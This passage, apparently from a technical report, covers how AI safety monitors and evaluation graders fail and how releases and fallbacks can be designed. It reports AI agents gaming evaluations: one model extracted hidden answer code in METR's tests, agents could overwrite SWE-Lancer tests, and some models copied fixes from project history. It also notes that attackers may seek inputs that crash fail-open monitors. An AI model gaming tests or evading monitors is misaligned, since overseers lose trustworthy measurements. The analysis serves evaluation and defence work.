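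The guard models also judged 54,179 answers from eight language models, with and without the retrieved passages in view. Showing the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts on average. People labelled a sample of 150 changes and found that 64% made the verdict worse. The guard models also ranked differently on this task. The smaller of the two general models was the second most stable on requests but the least stable on answers, so stability on one task was a poor predictor of stability on the other.

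Dilution explains little of this, since a single passage changed many verdicts and going from one passage to ten had only a modest further effect for most models. Random passages changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones for some guard models, but more for Llama Guard 4. Asking the general models to reason for longer helped only slightly, as did instructions that took the added documents into account. Training on requests with documents attached might work better, but She and colleagues didn't test it.

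A probe can also learn the format of its training data instead of the property its developers care about. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is taking a test or serving a real user. In ordinary training data, test questions look like a benchmark and real requests look casual, so format alone predicts the label. When the researchers wrote real requests in the style of a benchmark, the probes classified more than 94% of them as tests, at every layer examined. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from purpose learned to distinguish tests from real use.

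The remedy works only if someone suspects that the monitor relies on format. A monitor trained on harmful requests from security experts and harmless ones from chat logs could similarly rely on the experts' writing style to identify harmful requests. It would still score very well on held-out data from the same two sources.

Some probes cope with unfamiliar material. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) describes a probe that detects when a language model gives the wrong answer to a simple memory task, which pairs names with duties. On all six models tested, the probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction changed. With two changes combined, it was still better on five of the six. These were controlled changes to an artificial task, much narrower than the shift from short prompts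 to whole code libraries.

### The same monitor in another language

Guard models often do worse outside English, according to the review of earlier tests in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). Even a large test set can miss this. M-ALERT, one of the benchmarks the paper describes, has 75,000 prompts but covers only five European languages, all with plenty of training data.

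*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guard models on a multilingual dataset called RTP-LX. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful messages caught, and has a maximum of 100:

| Guard model | English | Spanish | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.3 | 52.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 91.5 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
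| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

WildGuard is the best of the three in English and by far the worst in Arabic. Qwen3Guard scores 2.4 points lower in English but drops little in other languages, so it is the better choice for almost any service with users in several languages. Llama Guard 3's scores vary least across languages, but they are mediocre on this dataset. The figures come from the developers of a competing product, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, though a 71-point gap in Arabic is unlikely to be an artefact.

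In a smaller comparison, *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) checked two guard models against human judgements of answers to 50 harmful prompts in each language. Qwen Guard agreed with the human labels on 100% of the answers in Korean and 70% in Swahili, while Gemma Guard agreed on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. With only 50 prompts per language, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen Guard in Swahili runs from about 55% to 82%. The human judges also read the answers in Korean translation, so translation errors may account for some of the disagreement in the other languages.

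The choice of score can make a monitor's weakness in one language look milder. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports results on 100 simple harmful messages, translated into several languages. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, scored 98.99 in English and 75.78 in Bengali. These numbers match F1 scores for 98 and 61 messages caught. Because the test contains no harmless messages, every flag is correct, which raises the F1 score above the share of messages caught. Reading 75.78 as that share would suggest about 24 misses in Bengali, but the model missed 39. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, also caught 98 messages in English and caught 91 in Bengali.

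## How do graders and evaluation harnesses go wrong, and how are they checked?

Graders make the same two kinds of mistake as monitors. A grader can reject a correct answer, often because the answer has an unexpected form, or it can accept a wrong or empty one. The harness can also distort a score, because the computing environment affects how well the model does or because the model behaves in a way the scoring rules don't account for.

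The effect of a grader's mistakes depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of the tasks correctly, and the grader rejects a share *r* of correct answers and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones. Then

measured score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers (*r*) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (*a*), a model that is right on 20% of tasks scores 27%, and one that is right on 90% scores 86.5%. Only about one in 73 of the weaker model's recorded failures is really a correct answer, compared with one in three of the stronger model's. A grading error that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore account for many of the recorded failures once models do well on it.

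### Correct answers that fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. The grader runs each project's own tests on the model's code. Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

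In 49 of the 82, the tests depended on details the task didn't require. One problem called for a program to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed with an import error. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

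OpenAI picked the 138 problems because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests cause failures, so the 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 problems. If the other 362 were sound, 16.4% of the full set would be faulty. The selection also made overly lenient tests hard to find, since o3 would usually pass problems that had them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

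A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests needed a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and correctly placed it in a later release of the software. Passing such a task suggests that the model was trained on the project's later history. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

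OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. That estimate could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

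The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

Mistakes in the reference answers or problem statements can have the same effect as unfair tests. FrontierMath is the research institute Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together these make up 42% of the original 350. Scores rose but the ranking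 of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement. The errors would therefore have mattered little to someone who only wanted to rank models, but they would have misled anyone judging how close models were to solving every problem.

### Wrong and empty answers that pass

τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer requests, such as changing a flight. In 38% of its airline tasks, the request is impossible under the airline's rules, and the right response is to refuse. The grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned empty responses, and it passed all of those tasks. Its score of 38% beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable language model of the time.

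Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for agents. In seven, a passing grade didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task, and seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the skill being tested, or couldn't complete even with it. Several of these faults came from tests that were too narrow. KernelBench, which measures how well models write fast programs for graphics processors, checked the programs on random numbers but always arranged them in the same shapes and memory layouts. Programs that would fail on other arrangements passed, which inflated the measured rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

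Random inputs can also fail to expose a wrong program. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a program that always returns zero will pass if the grader tests it only on negative numbers.

The grader for CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, could pass attacks that had not worked. One kind of attack makes a database pause, and the grader checked the database's log for the pause command. An agent could pass by putting the command somewhere it never ran, which raised scores by 32.5%. Agents also passed another type of task suspiciously often in trial runs. The task was to make the application under attack contact a certain server, but the developers found that agents could contact the server directly. Blocking direct contact lowered success rates by 10%.

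Some tasks allow a far more reliable grader. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean or Rocq. Epoch AI uses Lean to grade answers to 68 unsolved problems. The remaining risk is that a Lean translation misstates the original problem, so that a valid proof answers the wrong question. Of the 68 translations, 50 came from a Google project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18.

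### When the environment changes the score

The score of an agent that writes and runs programs depends on how much memory and processor time it gets. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of faults in the computing setup. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, but the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

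Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of six settings with the same model, harness and tasks. Between the strictest setting and no limit at all, the score rose by 6 percentage points. The rise had two causes:

- Up to about three times the recommended resources, setup errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed. Most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.
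- Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

Compiling CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, was one of the tasks that benefited from extra memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the usual amount raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the task is stopped, close enough together that the score is about the same at either. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

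Changes to live websites can also break evaluation tasks. In OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, they broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. Zhu and colleagues say this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Since 13 tasks are 28% of 46, an agent would have to have solved all 13 before the sites changed to lose that much, so most agents probably lost less.

A harness can also count network errors as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a run in which the model Grok 4 solved one of 48 problems, a score of 2%. Connection errors affected eight of the problems, and the harness generally marked those as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. If it had solved them at the same rate as the other 40, it would have scored about 2.5%. Epoch published the number of errors next to the score, so readers can do these calculations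 themselves.

A harness also controls what a model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. OpenAI was surprised when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten commercial video games, scored only 7.8%. It examined the attempts and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

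ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness treats all models alike and lets them carry forward only their own visible notes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for different settings of how much the model reasons:

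| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better without any reasoning than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models, and the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use OpenAI's products. Neither is faulty, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

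### Behaviour that the rules did not foresee

Some models pass tasks without solving them, which scoring rules usually don't account for. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

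The hardest cases to score are those in which a model might have solved the task honestly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

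| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries ten very long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, its time horizon is shorter than, equal to or longer than the length of these tasks. When the set has few long tasks, a few such decisions can change the estimate a lot.

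METR normally counts cheating as failure, which probably gives too low a figure because Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

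An evaluator can estimate the effect of a shortcut by blocking it and running the test again. In programming tasks taken from public projects, a model can copy the real solution from the project's later history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had done this. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built a stricter harness that hides the history until scoring and blocks most internet access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, scores in the standard and strict harnesses differed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 7.5 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. The shortcut therefore also affects comparisons between models, though some of the difference may come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as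 reading documentation.

### Language models as graders

A language model can grade answers in an unexpected form better than ordinary code can, but features unrelated to correctness can affect its grades. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, used a language model to grade tasks with no possible answer. Its developers hadn't checked the accuracy of this grader, which accepted an empty reply. According to Zhu and colleagues, this error and a fault in the text matching together raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

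When a language model grader chooses the better of two answers, their order can affect its choice. An evaluator can measure this by showing every pair in both orders. Suppose two models are equally good, and the grader judges 100 pairs of their answers. In 80 pairs it makes the same choice in both orders, 40 for each model. In 15 it chooses whichever answer comes first, and in 5 whichever comes second. If the grader saw each pair only once, with model A's answer first, A would win 40 + 15 = 55 times and B 45. Showing both orders and counting the 20 inconsistent pairs as ties removes this false lead.

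Graders also need metamorphic tests for length and format, like those for monitors. The evaluator can add to a wrong answer a paragraph that repeats what it already says, or remove the headings and bold type from a correct one, and see whether the grade changes. A grader biased toward long answers would give an advantage to any model that writes more.

A consistent grader can still be wrong, so the evaluator also needs human-graded answers to check it against. These should include difficult tasks and answers from strong models, because a grader that can't solve a problem may have trouble recognising an unusual correct solution. Easy examples alone would make the grader look more accurate than it is on the cases that decide a ranking.

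### Checking a grader on one small task

Suppose a task asks for a Python function `unique(items)` that returns a list of the distinct values in `items`. A developer writes this grader, which expects one exact answer:

```python
def grade(unique):
    return unique([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]
```

The developer first runs a known correct solution, which keeps the first copy of each value, and it passes. A function that does nothing fails, as it should. Many graders pass both checks without anyone noticing a fault.

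The developer next tries correct solutions that work differently. One returns the values in ascending order, `[1, 3]`, and the grader rejects it even though the task doesn't specify an order. The developer also tries deliberately broken solutions. One returns the first two items of any list, and the grader passes it.

The developer rewrites the grader to ignore order and adds more lists:

```python
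def grade(unique):
    for items in ([3, 1, 3], [2, 2], [5, 4, 5, 6]):
        answer = unique(items)
        if sorted(answer) != sorted(set(items)):
            return False
    return True
```

This version fixes both faults and introduces two new ones. The empty solution returns `None`, which Python can't sort, so the grader crashes. A solution that empties the list and returns it now passes, because the grader works out the right answer from that same list and ends up comparing two empty lists. To fix both, the developer gives the solution a copy of the list, `unique(items.copy())`, and fails any answer that isn't a list before trying to sort it.

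| Solution | Right verdict | Exact-answer grader | Any-order grader | Repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each value | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Returns the values in ascending order | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Crash | Fail |
| Returns the first two items | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Empties the list and returns it | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

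The developer has to rerun every solution after each repair. Rerunning only the two solutions that had exposed faults in the exact-answer grader would have missed both new faults. It also helps to have several people or models write solutions from the description alone, because someone who knows that the tests expect `[3, 1]` is unlikely to think of sorting.

Repeated runs can expose verdicts that depend on chance. Another correct solution, `list(set(items))`, returns the values in the order Python stores them, which for words can change each time Python starts. If the exact-answer grader had used words instead of numbers, it would have passed this solution on some runs and failed it on others. The developer should restart Python for each run, because the order would stay the same within one session.

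The developer should then vary the time and memory limits. A simple correct solution compares each new value with every distinct value found so far. For a list of 20,000 different values, that means about 200 million comparisons, which could take several seconds. With a limit of a few seconds, the solution might pass on a fast computer and fail on a busy one. If doubling the limit changes whether the solution passes, the developer should either raise the limit or state in the task that speed matters.

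Finally, people need to check real answers, because models will produce some that the developer didn't think of. Suppose the code grader and a language model disagree on 60 of 1,000 answers. A person can read all 60, but should also read a random sample of the other 940, including passes, since both graders may make the same mistake. If the person finds no grading mistakes in a sample of 100, then by the rule of three the upper bound on the error rate among the 940 is about 3%.

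Independence also matters in grading. In the benchmark *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve published machine-learning results without access to the final test data, and a separate agent computes the score with the standard code. Another agent inspects the record of each run for attempts to game the evaluation, and the developers compared its judgements with people's.

A repair may also change old scores. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in the grader for one FrontierMath problem and regraded its saved answers, which gave credit to five versions of OpenAI's models. In another problem the question was wrong, so the saved answers were useless and Epoch had to rerun the stronger models. Terminal-Bench now marks this distinction in its version numbers. A change in the first number means users must rerun the models, a change in the second means they can regrade saved answers,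 and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

### How much evidence does a checking tool need?

Checking every grader this thoroughly would be expensive. Engineers in aviation and the car industry face the same problem with the programs they use to build and test software. Through a process called tool qualification, they decide how much evidence to demand for each tool based on what would happen if it made a mistake.

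In aviation, DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft, and DO-330 covers the tools. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces work that the standard requires and nobody checks its output. There are five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on how the developers use the tool and on how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be:

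| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool whose output becomes part of the software | Checking tool that also justifies skipping other work | Other checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A compiler or code generator faces the strictest requirements because it can put an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a checking tool can only miss an error that is already there. At TQL-5, a checking tool's users mainly have to state what it should do and show that it does so in their own setting. They don't need evidence of how its makers developed it. The requirements are higher if the developers rely on the tool's result to skip a different check, because an error the tool misses then has one fewer chance of being caught.

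Under ISO 26262, which covers cars, a tool needs qualification if a fault in it could introduce an error into a safety-related system or let one go undetected, unless the rest of the development process would very probably prevent or catch the mistake. When a tool does need qualification, engineers have to justify their confidence in it, for example by testing it or showing a good record of earlier use. The recommended methods depend on how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be.

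The same reasoning applies to AI evaluation, though neither standard was written for it. A grader used to chart progress during training needs little evidence that it works, particularly if someone reads a sample of the answers. The same grader needs far more evidence if a company uses it to decide that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks and nobody reads the answers.

The purpose of an evaluation also determines which grading mistakes are dangerous. Accepting bad answers makes a model look better than it is in a test of helpful skills, but in a test of dangerous skills the worse fault is rejecting good answers, because it makes the model look safer than it is. The unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified led to underestimates of coding ability, and OpenAI tracks coding progress as part of its safety framework. Developers of dangerous-skill tests should therefore take extra care to collect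 unusual correct solutions, and should treat every crash, timeout and lost connection as a missing result rather than a failure by the model.

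## How should a monitor be released, and what should it do when it fails?

On 18 November 2025, a fault in a bot detector cut off much of the traffic that passes through Cloudflare, the company whose firewall caused the 2019 outage. The detector monitors web traffic with a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Website owners can block requests by score. The model reads a configuration file that lists its features, the traits it uses to score a request. Cloudflare sends a new file to all its servers every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bot.

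Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a database change at 11:05 UTC. The program that builds the file asks the database for the columns of a table, and the change made a second set of the same columns visible to it. The duplicates pushed the file over a limit of 200 features. The detector normally used about 60, so the limit had looked generous. (Cloudflare says that the rows more than doubled, which doesn't fully explain how 60 became more than 200.)

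The limit was there for speed, because the software reserves memory for the features in advance. The check on the limit worked and reported an error. But the code that received the error used `unwrap`, a Rust method that stops the program if a result is an error.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that relays traffic, and the two versions failed differently. On the new proxy, any request that depended on the bot detector got an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so website owners who blocked bots also blocked many people, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing. In a monitor where high scores mean danger, a default of zero would let everything through without a visible error.

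The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Engineers took almost three more hours to find the cause and restore most of the traffic, which they did at 14:30 by sending out an earlier version of the file. The errors came and went at first, and the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare says the errors fluctuated because only part of the database had the change, so each new file could be good or bad. Hicks, in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage & Why One Change Can Have Widespread Impacts*, attributes the fluctuation to servers loading the file at different times. Cloudflare's explanation is probably better, since its engineers could see the files.

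### Open, closed or stale

A monitor that breaks can let traffic through (fail open), stop it (fail closed), or continue with the last configuration that worked (fail stale). After a second outage in December, Cloudflare started an engineering programme called Code Orange, which it completed in spring 2026. Its systems now fail stale where possible. Where they can't, each team has chosen between failing open and failing closed by asking whether reduced service is better than none. If the bot detector received an unreadable file today, it would keep using the old one, or let traffic through if it had none.

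The cost of each choice depends on how much traffic it affects. Suppose a monitor handles ten million requests a day and works 99.9% of the time, which leaves 10,000 requests a day without a normal verdict. Suppose also that one request in 10,000 is harmful, that the working monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and that the previous configuration misses 20%. The table gives the average results for those 10,000 requests:

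| Behaviour | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.1 | 10 |
| Fail open | 1 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 9,999 |
| Fail stale | 0.2 | 10 |

Over the whole day, failing open raises misses from 100 to about 101. Failing closed raises the number of harmless requests blocked from about 10,000 to about 20,000. Failing closed is therefore worth it only if a miss does at least about 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request.

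That ratio applies if failures are spread evenly over the traffic, but often they aren't. If the monitor crashes only on one file format, and 1% of requests in that format are harmful, then 100 of the 10,000 requests are harmful. A miss then has to be only more than 99 times as harmful as a wrong block for failing closed to be better. Anyone who wants to get past a monitor that fails open also has a reason to look for inputs that crash it.

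Failures can also come all at once. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time still fails for almost nine hours a year, and a single outage of that length would affect about 3.65 million requests. If the monitor failed open, about 365 harmful requests would go through unexamined. If it failed closed, every user would lose the service for the whole outage.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as a trade-off between security and reliability. Failing open suits a monitor for spam or rude language, where each miss does little harm and someone can delete the message later. Failing closed suits a monitor that guards against help with biological weapons, or one that checks an agent's commands before the agent deletes files or sends money. An operator can also disable only the dangerous functions, so that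 a chatbot whose monitor is down can still answer questions but can't run programs.

Failing stale helps only when the new configuration is at fault, even though it looks best in the table. It doesn't help when a message crashes the classifier or a server loses power. An old configuration can also be wrong for the current system. If a developer updates the monitored model and the monitor falls back to a probe trained on the previous one, the probe's scores may no longer suit the threshold, as Shire and Kim found. The operator needs to set a maximum age for old configurations and decide what happens when one exceeds it.

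### Blocking an answer or reviewing it later

A monitor that reviews messages after delivery can queue them during an outage and review them when it recovers, so it doesn't have to choose between failing open and failing closed. At ten million requests a day, a three-hour outage leaves 1.25 million messages waiting. If the monitor has 20% spare capacity, it clears them in 15 hours. The worst failure for this kind of monitor is losing the records, because then nobody can review the messages.

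The drawback of asynchronous monitoring is delay, since a review that finishes the next day can't bring back a deleted database. Anthropic covers asynchronous monitoring and blocking interventions under separate headings in a risk assessment.

Operators can require an agent to wait for the monitor only before actions that could be harmful or hard to reverse. An agent that reads a public web page can continue without waiting, and the monitor checks the record afterwards. Before the agent changes a production system, it has to wait for the monitor's verdict, and if none arrives, the change is blocked. Most actions are harmless and easy to reverse, so most of the agent's work goes ahead without delay even if the monitor is slow.

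### Releasing a new version in stages

Cloudflare had long released new software gradually, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically returned to the old version if something went wrong. It didn't do this with configuration files, which reached the whole network within seconds. In its Code Orange plan, Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change the whole network that quickly, although a bot detector does have to keep up with changes in bots.

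For a monitor, the sequence could have four steps:

1. In shadow running, the new version reads live traffic and records its verdicts, but only the old version's verdicts count.
2. The new version then decides for a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%.
3. If the error rates, delays and number of flags stay within limits set in advance, the share grows in steps to 100%.
4. If any of them goes outside its limits, the system returns to the old version without waiting for a person.

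Shadow running lets engineers compare two versions on identical messages. Suppose that out of 100,000 messages, the old version flags 100, the new one flags 180, and 90 messages get flags from both. Then the new version alone flags 90 messages, and the old version alone flags 10. In a few hours, people can read all 100 messages on which the versions differ. The 10 deserve particular attention because some may be harmful messages that the new version would miss.

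A version in shadow mode still uses processors and memory. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was in a mode that blocked nothing, but it still stopped the company's traffic. The new version therefore needs its own limits on computing power, and preferably its own machines. Shadow mode also can't show how the rest of the system reacts to a verdict. A program might mishandle "no verdict", and nobody would find out until the new version was making real decisions.

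Releasing a monitor to a small share of traffic limits the damage from a bad version. On a service with ten million requests a day, a faulty monitor that blocks everything would block about 700 requests if it ran on 1% of traffic and the system took ten minutes to detect the fault. It would block 1.25 million if it ran on all traffic and the release took three hours to reverse.

But a small release reveals some faults much better than others. One per cent of the traffic is 100,000 requests a day. If the new version doubles the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it produces about 200 false alarms a day instead of 100. Chance would usually move the total by only about 10, so the change is obvious within a day. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day. However, the same traffic contains only about 10 harmful requests a day. If the miss rate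 rises from 10% to 50%, the monitor misses five of them instead of one, and nothing in the traffic identifies the missed ones. To measure misses, engineers have to run stored harmful messages through the new version before each step.

The first users also need to resemble the later ones. Cloudflare starts with free customers because an error harms them less. But if only paying customers upload long legal documents, a monitor that fails on such documents will pass the early stages. An operator can catch such failures sooner by including a few volunteers from every large customer group in the first release.

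Switching off a component is also a release. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually increasing the amount of data its firewall could examine. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the increase, so engineers turned it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it had never before used its emergency switch on a rule that runs other rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read its results and stopped with an error. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. The new proxy, which had the worse failure in November, handled the skipped rule correctly.

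An operator should test rollback, including the emergency switches, as well as release. Rollback also has to restore all the parts that depend on each other. If a probe, its threshold and the model it reads were released together, reverting only one of them can create a combination that nobody has tested.

Cloudflare built a component called Snapstone, which gives configuration changes the same gradual release, health checks and automatic rollback as software. Its engineers also practise for emergencies, and more than 200 people took part in a drill in April 2026. Cloudflare did this partly because some of the tools its engineers needed in an outage had depended on the network that was down.

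### Checks on the monitor itself

A monitor can reject a bad configuration before using it. The function below keeps the current one if anything goes wrong:

```python
def update(current, path):
    try:
        new = load(path)
        check(new)
    except Exception as error:
        alert(error)
        return current
    return new
```

The `check` function can confirm that the file has no more than 200 features and no duplicates, that the threshold is a number between 0 and 1, and that the probe belongs to the model now running. It can also run the new configuration on 50 messages known to be harmful and 50 known to be harmless. Checking for duplicates would have caught Cloudflare's file even if it had stayed within the limit.

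The call to `alert` matters as much as the fallback. Without it, the monitor could reject every new file for months and seem healthy. The function also needs a `current` configuration to return. There may be none in memory after a restart, so the monitor should keep a copy on disk. If it has no copy, it should fail open or closed, as the operator has chosen.

Limits on time and memory protect the monitor from individual messages. A small compressed file can expand to many gigabytes, so the monitor should stop unpacking it at a fixed size and return "no verdict". If the monitor processes 64 messages together and one causes a crash, the other 63 lose their verdicts too. It can rerun those 63 separately, but it needs a limit on retries, or the bad message will keep crashing it. Error reporting needs limits too. During the November outage, Cloudflare's debugging tools used so much processor time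 collecting details of each error that they slowed the traffic that still worked.

Drift detection compares current traffic and verdicts with those from an earlier period. If a monitor normally flags 100 of every 100,000 requests, a count below 70 or above 130 is very unlikely to be due to chance. An alarm set at those levels would catch a sudden failure on a common kind of input. A person would still have to investigate, because the alarm wouldn't show whether the monitor or the users had changed.

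For small groups, the comparison takes longer. If the monitor reads 1,000 Swahili messages a day and flags one on average, a day without flags happens 37% of the time, but five in a row happen less than 1% of the time. A faster check is to send test messages with known verdicts through every route that real messages take, several times a day, and confirm that each verdict appears in the log. This tests the connections between the parts as well as the classifier.

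Random human audits catch mistakes that leave these totals unchanged. Like the random checks in a cascade, they rarely find an individual miss, but they can reveal that the monitor received empty text or text with all the Arabic removed. The auditors should also read messages with no verdict and recheck flags that earlier reviewers dismissed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, and the tasks then stayed in use longer than they should have.

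### Strict or forgiving software

Programmers disagree about what software should do with input that breaks the rules. Jon Postel, an early designer of the internet, wrote around 1980 that a program should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. Under this rule, which became known as the robustness principle, a program should use a message that has a small error if its meaning is clear. The rule helped computers with slightly different software to communicate.

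Critics argue that tolerance lets errors spread. A faulty program can send bad messages for years without anyone noticing, until a stricter receiver rejects them. By then, the fault is hard to trace and hard to fix. Martin Thomson and David Schinazi added in 2023 that a common error can become an unofficial standard that every new program has to copy.

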